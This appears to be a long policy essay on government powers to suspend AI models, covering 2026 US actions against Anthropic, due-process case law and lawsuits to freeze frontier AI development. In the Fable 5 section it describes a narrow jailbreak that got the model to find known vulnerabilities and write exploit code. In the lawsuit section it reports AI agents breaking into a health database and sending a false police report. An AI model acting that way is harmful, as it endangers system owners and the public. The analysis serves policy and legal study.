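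Milder measures can backfire too. In January 2009 a Dutch court unexpectedly ordered the prosecution of the anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders for hate speech. The political scientists Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese interviewed the same group of about a thousand voters before and after the decision, and found that it raised support for his party by one to five percentage points among people who moderately favored the assimilation of minorities. The before-and-after design makes this unusually good evidence of a short-term effect, but the study concerns a trial, which gives a politician publicity and leaves his party free to benefit.

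Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, including the detention of suspects without trial. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a fall in the risk of new attacks, and the overall pattern fitted a backlash better than deterrence. Spain saw a more encouraging result after it banned the party Batasuna in 2003. The Basque armed group ETA gave up violence in 2011, but arrests had badly weakened it by then, so the ban may be only part of the reason.

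A backlash of this kind matters less for AI because an AI model has no voters. A closer parallel is that people can regroup after a restriction, as when Move Forward's members founded a new party within days of the ban. A restricted developer's engineers can likewise take what they know to a rival.

### Why some cases stayed limited

A court or parliament had some check on almost every power described here, but these checks mattered only if they worked in time and the government could not get around them.

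| Case | Who could stop the measure | What happened | Stayed limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebert's decrees, 1923–24 | Parliament | Ebert gave the powers back | Yes |
| Budget decree, 1930 | Parliament | It revoked the decree; the president dissolved it | No |
| Takeover of Prussia, 1932 | State Court | It ruled after three months and changed little | No |
| AKP closure case, 2008 | Constitutional Court | The vote fell one short of the majority required | Yes |
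| Lesotho, 2020 | High Court | It reversed the dissolution of parliament within weeks | Yes |
| El Salvador, 2020–21 | Supreme Court | The president defied three rulings, and the judges were later purged | No |
| Navalny's organizations, 2021 | Moscow City Court | It approved the ban in a closed hearing | No |
| South Korea, 2024 | National Assembly | It voted down martial law within hours | Yes |

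The two decree cases from Weimar fell under the same article of the constitution. They differed mainly because Ebert wanted the republic to survive and Hindenburg did not much care. But a flaw in the rules also made Hindenburg's task easier by letting him dissolve the parliament that was supposed to restrain him. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-Yeol, tried something similar by sending troops to the National Assembly. The assembly was still able to check him, partly because people took risks to make that possible. Enough members got past the troops to vote, crowds gathered outside, and some soldiers hesitated.

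A court's speed seems to matter as much as its independence. Lesotho's High Court acted while parliament could still be restored, whereas the German State Court left the Prussian takeover in place long enough for it to become entrenched. Peltz finds more generally that abuse is less likely where there is an independent high court, opposition parties can investigate the government, and the emergency provisions are well designed. These features tend to occur together in healthy democracies, so it is unclear how much any one of them would help a country without the others.

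Requiring more approvals doesn't always prevent abuse. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to consent. One possible reason is that governments sometimes skip a demanding procedure. Similarly, if a law on stopping AI models made lawful action very slow, officials could turn to an older, vaguer power with fewer conditions.

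## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026?

Congress had passed no law for stopping an AI model when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026, so officials used laws written for other purposes. In February and March, the Pentagon used procurement law to remove the company from its supply chain. In June, the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models. Only the June order was clearly a preemptive restriction. The Pentagon was mainly refusing to buy from Anthropic, although one part of its action would have gone much further than that.

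### The supply-chain designation

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. If the company refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26.

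The next day, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal notices dated March 3 designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that let the government exclude vendors whose products pose a risk of sabotage or similar interference. Section 3252 covers defense contracts, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. According to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, no American company had received such a designation before.

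The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He feared Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

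Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other one, and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a model the military was already using. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

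Lin thought the government's behavior was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion, reports that the majority read the 2018 act to cover any risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to stop it from working, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new version of Claude through training, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse military tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act was aimed at deception and subversion,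 and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's objection is strong because every frontier developer retrains its models. If ordinary retraining can satisfy the trigger, officials can target almost any developer. This matters less in procurement, where the Pentagon can already choose its suppliers, than it would in a law on shutting down models.

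The two rulings interpret different statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the rulings conflict on urgency. Lin found no emergency that excused the government from hearing Anthropic before it acted, while the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear the company afterwards.

*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

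### From release to return

The June episode lasted about three weeks. The main dates come from two public accounts by Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. It gives Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners |
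| June 12 | At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department's letter bars all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets about 100 US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stays offline |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

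Nextgov reported that the order also disrupted the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos model. Mythos came back in stages, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for its other American and foreign partners.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department never published the letter or stated its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers. He considers that legal basis at least plausible, unlike the one for the Pentagon's designation. His view is somewhat more credible because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain case.

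The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco receives controlled designs from a colleague at the next desk, the law treats the designs as exported to India. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

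The bureau normally writes a new rule and invites public comment before requiring a license. To avoid that delay, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license, effective immediately. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government first enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model in June 2026.

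It is doubtful that the law reached as far as the order did. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's users never received them, so a control on the weights would have applied only to some of Anthropic's foreign staff.
- Dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled information. That would justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them.
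- Remote use of the model is the weakest case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote use. The House probably wouldn't have needed the bill if existing law clearly covered such use. That doesn't prove the order was unlawful, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, but it makes the department's silence about the order's legal basis harder to excuse.

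### The government's account

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that gave users "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He presented the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

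Several facts support this account. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Someone found a way past them within three days of the release. The source was also believable. News reports identified the trusted partner as Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet about the problem.

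The claim that Anthropic refused also has some independent support. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials had shown him good evidence and he had declined even to fix the weakness, they would have had little reason to expect a milder approach to work.

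### Anthropic's account

Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, saying it consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

Anthropic later tested this claim on several models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5.

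The company also explained why a jailbreak could succeed without being dangerous. It had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A jailbreak could therefore get past the filters without giving an attacker anything useful. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

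Anthropic added that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard industry-wide would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay earlier that month.

### What is known and what is disputed

| Claim | Status |
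|---|---|
| The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic described it publicly and both sides acted on it, but the letter is unpublished |
| Amazon researchers found the jailbreak | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Amazon took its findings to the government | Reported. Anthropic wrote only that officials had become aware of them |
| Officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Anthropic refused | Sacks says so, and Politico reported part of it. Anthropic's two accounts don't mention a request |
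| The jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon | Disputed |
| Other public models could do the same things | Supported by Anthropic's own tests |
| The government planned no similar controls on comparable models | Reported |

On June 12 Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of flaws. On June 30 it acknowledged that Fable had also written code to exploit one of them. This brought its account closer to what Sacks described, although code for one known flaw is far less than a general cyber weapon.

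Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts ended up with a favorable view of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

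### A poor fit between the order and the danger

The danger was that somebody would use Fable for cyberattacks, but the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers that way, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital's security team in Canada lost the model. Rozenshtein points out that the order might also have kept some of the researchers who could fix the problem from working on it.

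The order's coverage of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain. Partners with access to Mythos already had the same model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have had a separate worry about foreign access to Mythos, but it never publicly explained one. It readmitted Mythos users four days before it lifted the restriction on Fable, which suggests it did not consider Mythos the more urgent problem.

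Officials had enough evidence to demand information from Anthropic at once. A credible report of a jailbreak in a model this capable might also have justified a pause of a few days while they checked the report. They most needed to find out whether other models gave the same help, because if they did, taking Fable offline would have prevented almost no harm. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 had the same ability, and testers could have verified this quickly. The first weekend of the suspension is therefore easier to defend than the two weeks that followed.

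A narrower measure was also available. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. While engineers built it, the company could perhaps have diverted a wider range of coding requests to an older model, which would have annoyed some customers but left the rest of the service running. Sacks would answer that the government did ask for a fix. But a refusal to fix the problem could justify ordering the company to do so, and wouldn't necessarily justify withdrawing the whole model.

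### Was Anthropic singled out?

The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order. Rozenshtein reports that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Lin later found that the government's actions in February and March were retaliation. This history, along with the reported lack of a plan to control comparable models, gives some reason to suspect that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a company they liked.

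There is also an innocent explanation. The order came from a different department, after a report by a company that had no evident wish to harm Anthropic. Fable was new, and Anthropic had advertised the underlying model as the best in the world at finding and exploiting flaws, so an official with no grudge might well have examined it before other models. Lin's findings concern earlier decisions by other people, so they can't show why the Commerce Department acted in June.

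Running the same tests on rival models would have been the best way to tell these explanations apart. If GPT-5.5 had also failed, the government would have had to restrict both models or explain why it treated them differently.

### Notice, reasons and review

If Sacks is right that officials first asked for a fix, Anthropic had some informal warning, but it may not have known that an order would follow, or on what legal basis. Very short notice is sometimes necessary, because publicity about a jailbreak can lead more people to try it. A weakness in a model that anyone could use also justified haste better than anything Lin found in the Pentagon's case, where the military controlled when it installed new versions.

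The government's failure to give reasons is much harder to defend. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company already had the model and its test results, and it had seen what it believed was the report behind the order. Withholding the details from Anthropic therefore protected little and made the weakness harder to fix.

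No court reviewed the order, so its legality remains untested and another administration could use the same method. Anthropic complied, called the matter a misunderstanding and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the statute behind the export regulations exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. Anthropic also had business reasons to avoid a fight. Bove notes that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale.

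### How the order ended

The restriction was short compared with most emergency powers, and the government eased it in stages. Anthropic built a fix and government researchers tested it. This process is the part of the episode that deserves the most credit. Perez describes it as a kind of structured reopening that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

But the order had no published end date, and no public document set out in advance what Anthropic had to do. The announcement of Fable's return also included promises that had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to important new models, set up teams to work on shared priorities, and provide computing power for government research. It presented these promises as an extension of work it was already doing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to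 ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Some of these commitments may be good policy, and the government may not have insisted on them. But a company whose main product is offline is in a poor position to refuse a request. Without written conditions for ending the order, nobody outside the talks can tell which commitments the government required before lifting it.

### When the order would have been justified

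A brief suspension of Fable would have been justified if the jailbreak gave users dangerous abilities they could not easily get elsewhere, if Anthropic had seen the evidence and refused to block those abilities, and if no partial measure could have worked in time. The government would still have owed the company written reasons within days and should have tested similar models in the same way.

The facts made public so far don't meet these conditions. Anthropic's tests count against the first, and the CAISI researchers' reported view of the safeguards makes it even less likely. The second depends on a conversation that the two sides describe differently. The third looks doubtful because a filter did solve the problem. Secret evidence could change this judgment, for example if intelligence showed that a foreign group was already using the jailbreak in an attack. Nothing public suggests that,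 and officials could have told Anthropic's security staff about it privately.

It would be unfair to judge officials only by what Anthropic found out later. On the evening of June 12, they may have believed that a powerful hacking tool was loose. That belief could excuse quickly pausing the model, but it would not excuse including Mythos or withholding the details from the company that had to fix the problem.

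### OpenAI's delay by request

The government handled OpenAI differently. On June 26, the day some organizations regained access to Mythos, OpenAI announced after talks with officials that it would at first limit three new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. It released them generally on July 9. OpenAI said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, but considered the limited preview the best route to a wider release.

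The government did not order the delay. Perez traces its influence to voluntary testing agreements from 2024, and Executive Order 14409, signed in early June, expressly did not create a licensing requirement. But the request came two weeks after Fable became unavailable, and Nextgov reports that the lack of clarity about that order affected how other developers approached their releases.

A delay before release usually does less damage than a withdrawal, because customers haven't yet built anything on the model. The government could also learn about GPT-5.6 while a small group used it. For these reasons, the request was more proportionate than the order against Anthropic. It is also evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, though it doesn't explain why one developer got a request and the other a ban.

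The government's request to OpenAI allowed for less accountability than its order against Anthropic. Anthropic could at least have asked a court whether export law covers remote access to a model. OpenAI had agreed to wait, so it had no order to challenge, and the government never had to show that GPT-5.6 was dangerous.

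## Who should decide, and what hearing is the developer owed?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on its own authority, and no judge reviewed the order before the department lifted it. Until Congress decides who may halt an AI system, any department can do so if it finds a statute it can use.

### Choosing the decider

The ideal decision-maker would act fast, understand the technology and be hard to use against political opponents. No single institution does well on all three.

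| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Hours | Borrowed from officials | Weak |
| Independent regulator | Hours, if it has testers on duty | Strong | Moderate; depends on who appoints and dismisses its leaders |
| Court | Days for a temporary order, often years for a full case | Relies on the parties' experts | Strong while judges are independent |
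| Legislature | Months | Weak on individual cases | Mixed; it acts in public, but a majority can pick on a company |
| Several that must agree | That of the slowest | Combined | Strong if the bodies are truly separate |

Germany's rules on banning political parties are the strictest model. The politicians who apply for a ban have no vote on it, and six of the eight judges on the responsible panel of the Federal Constitutional Court must support it. Each house of parliament elects half of the court's judges by a two-thirds majority, so a governing party usually needs its opponents' votes to fill a seat. It also can't reward a helpful judge with reappointment, because judges serve a single twelve-year term.

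The procedure takes years, as the NPD cases showed, while a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. But the German court can also issue interim orders, as it did against the SRP's propaganda in July 1952, three months before it banned the party. An AI law could similarly allow quick temporary measures but require a much more demanding vote for lasting ones.

Requiring several bodies to agree before restricting a model means fewer harmless models are restricted, but more dangerous ones are missed. Suppose a regulator and a court would each restrict 90 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 20 percent of harmless ones. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, they will restrict only 4 percent of the harmless models but miss 19 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with the 10 percent either would miss alone. If both rely on the same faulty test, or the same party appointed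 them, the second body adds little protection.

Legislatures are too slow for emergencies, and they depend on the executive to enforce their decisions, even when a law names its target. In April 2024 Congress passed a law giving TikTok's Chinese owner about nine months to sell the video app or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

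Congress would do better to specify in advance what triggers a restriction and who decides whether to impose it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, argues that an agency would need new legislation anyway, because courts are suspicious of agencies that claim sweeping powers under old laws.

It seems best for a technical regulator to decide on the first few days of a restriction and for a court to decide on anything longer. A minister could ask the regulator to act but not order it to. In the United States, the court's role is especially important because a regulator's independence is fragile. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president.

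### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law. Due process usually requires a hearing beforehand, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies.

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse, saying it had gone bad. The company refused, and the inspectors shut down its whole business. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy rotten food without first hearing the owner. The company had argued that there was no emergency, since frozen poultry would keep until a court could hear the case. The justices left that question largely to lawmakers. But they said the owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to convince a jury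 that the food had been bad.

The justices were much less forgiving of the warehouse shutdown, which they called "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". Withdrawing an entire AI model over one weakness is open to the same criticism if a filter would address that weakness. The company also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was sound. That argument failed in 1908, but it is stronger for a model's weights, because they may be worth billions of dollars and officials could lock them away instead of deleting them.

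In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The justices noted that these criteria were more specific than Chicago's. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. A closure order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine.

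In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the agency that insures bank deposits had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. He was legally entitled to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court unanimously found this adequate, partly because the grand jury, independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. It warned that an unjustified delay could eventually violate the Constitution.

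The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no published trigger, no independent check on the evidence and no date for a hearing. Even the timetable in *Mallen* would be too slow for a frontier model, because much of the model's commercial life might pass before a decision.

### What *Mathews* would require

American courts decide how much process someone is owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire. He could object in writing beforehand, but he could get a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, after weighing three factors:

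- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the additional procedure.

Suppose a regulator wants to suspend a model because of a reported jailbreak. The developer's interest is purely commercial, which makes it less pressing than a disabled person's income. But the Court was reassured that Eldridge would receive back payments if he won his hearing, whereas a developer that wins its hearing can't recover the customers who have left. Even for Eldridge, back payments couldn't undo all the harm. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that he had already lost his home to foreclosure.

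The risk of a mistake is the strongest argument for hearing the developer early. The Court trusted the medical reports in Eldridge's case because doctors produce such reports routinely. AI testing has no comparable routine, and the people who report a jailbreak may not know whether the help it unlocks is dangerous or whether rival models give the same help. Showing the developer the jailbreak and asking for its response is the most useful safeguard and one of the easiest. A courtroom hearing with witnesses would add less at this stage, because both sides can run the test again.

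The government's interest depends on what the developer could do with a warning. If a company is about to publish a model's weights, warning it of an order may lead it to publish sooner, so the regulator should be free to act first. A company that only sells access through its own servers has much less opportunity to defeat an order, so consulting it for a few hours first would usually be safe. The regulator could skip the consultation if attackers were already using the jailbreak.

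Mark and Scher think due process poses little threat to a licensing system for AI, and worry more that ordinary agency procedure would be too slow. They still advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company waiting for its first license has a much weaker claim to a prior hearing than one with a lawful product on the market, which would be losing something it already has.

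### What judges can correct

*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the case about the deepwater drilling moratorium, shows that courts can review an emergency order quickly. Companies that served the oil industry sued on June 7. Judge Martin Feldman heard them on June 21 and blocked the moratorium the next day. He asked whether the Interior Department had rationally connected its findings to its order, and did not decide whether deepwater drilling was safe.

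Feldman thought it had not. The department's report discussed water deeper than 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet down. The order stopped work at 33 wells that already had permits, although most of the rigs had passed inspection since the disaster. He saw no sign that officials had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules. The report also implied that experts from the National Academy of Engineering had endorsed the moratorium, although five of them publicly disagreed with it.

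Environmental groups defended the blanket order. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, one of their lawyers compares it to grounding all 747s after one has crashed, until investigators know why. Feldman used the same comparison to argue the opposite, asking whether all airplanes were dangerous because one was. The answer depends on what the machines have in common. Grounding every 737 MAX made sense because they shared a design. Feldman's opinion mentions a test in which equipment meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a well failed on three of six rigs. Those failures suggested a wider problem, so he was probably too dismissive of the department's fears. An order covering several AI models would also need evidence that they share the weakness.

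The companies' victory gained them very little. On July 12 the department replaced the moratorium with another of the same scope, with fuller reasons and more evidence, according to the appeals court's opinion (Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*). In the twenty days between the companies' victory and the second moratorium, an official told the industry that a new one was coming, so firms had little reason to pay for restarting work. The department lifted the second moratorium in October, before any court had ruled on its legality.

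Feldman held the government in contempt and ordered it to pay about $530,000 of the companies' legal costs. The appeals court reversed this because his injunction had covered only the original moratorium. One judge dissented because she thought the department's tactics seriously threatened the courts' power to punish contempt, according to a law firm's commentary, Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium*. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), a law professor's blog post, calls Feldman's contempt ruling "beyond the pale".

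The second moratorium was better in one respect, because the department had to explain itself properly. But an AI developer could win in court the same way and still never get its model back online. A law could prevent this by requiring an authority that has lost to get the judge's permission before reissuing an order of the same scope. The law should also guarantee court review. Feldman relied on the general statute for challenging federal agencies, which mostly does not apply to export controls like those used against Anthropic.

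### The suit to halt frontier development

Courts can also impose restrictions. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which starts with the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that AI agents have since got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

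The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
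- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

A full trial could take years, so much would depend on whether the nonprofits could get a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmentalists tried to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it could harm whales. The Supreme Court said that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. A developer trying to block a government order in federal court would have to pass the same test.

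*Winter* would govern the nonprofits' suit only if the suit moved to federal court, which is unlikely because the claims rest on state law and several defendants are headquartered in California. California judges consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more before the case is decided. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

The difference could matter because the complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Under *Winter*, a 25 percent chance is hard to call likely, and Amodei was not predicting a catastrophe before a lawsuit ended. *Winter* therefore has the same weakness as any rule that requires disaster to be more likely than not. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that courts had always been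 flexible and had sometimes granted relief on a lower likelihood of harm. California's test leaves more room for such relief.

Even so, the nonprofits would struggle to win a freeze on all frontier development. Their legal theory is new, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on it the day after they sued. They must also show that the companies' conduct has cost them money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they have had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the balance of hardships may be a bigger obstacle. A freeze would impose enormous costs on five developers and their customers while leaving foreign developers free to continue.

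The evidence would better support a narrower order, because the reported break-ins are stronger evidence of how companies test and supervise agents than of whether superintelligence would be lawful. A judge could require the companies to keep dangerous tests off the open internet until an outside expert had approved the tests' containment. The court could enforce that order without defining superintelligence or predicting what it would do.

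State officials have brought similar cases. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for a temporary injunction to stop it from building new models without independent guardrails. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this motion was still pending in November. It adds that eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

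These suits mean the public doesn't have to depend on a federal government that may be unwilling to act. They also let elected state officials choose their targets. OpenAI replied to Florida that it had paused training its most capable models, and that safety policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit is less vulnerable to this objection because it names five competitors.

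### Evidence the developer can't see

A court that accepts secret evidence too easily can make a grave decision that nobody can check. In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in the polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election. On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis released declassified intelligence summaries that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although it had confirmed the first-round result that week and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff.

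The summaries gave the intelligence services' conclusions but little of the underlying evidence. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in the governing coalition, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns in question. This report did not disprove foreign interference, but Georgescu's lawyers could have used it to challenge part of the case if the court had given them time.

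In January 2025 the Venice Commission published a report on when courts may cancel elections, without ruling on the facts of the Romanian case. The Commission said that courts should cancel an election only in exceptional circumstances and should specify the violations and the evidence for them. It said courts may use classified intelligence as context but should not rely on it alone, because outsiders could not verify it.

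The same rule would work well for AI and often be easier to follow. An intelligence service that learns of a jailbreak from an informant can give the method to independent testers. If they reproduce it, the regulator can show the developer their results without revealing the informant. Secret evidence is harder to replace when it concerns people's plans, such as a plot to steal a model's weights. Such evidence might justify the first few days of an order, but it should not be the only basis for a longer one.

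American courts have set some limits on secrecy. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it declined to consider classified material that the government had withheld from the company. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that refusal in a separate opinion.

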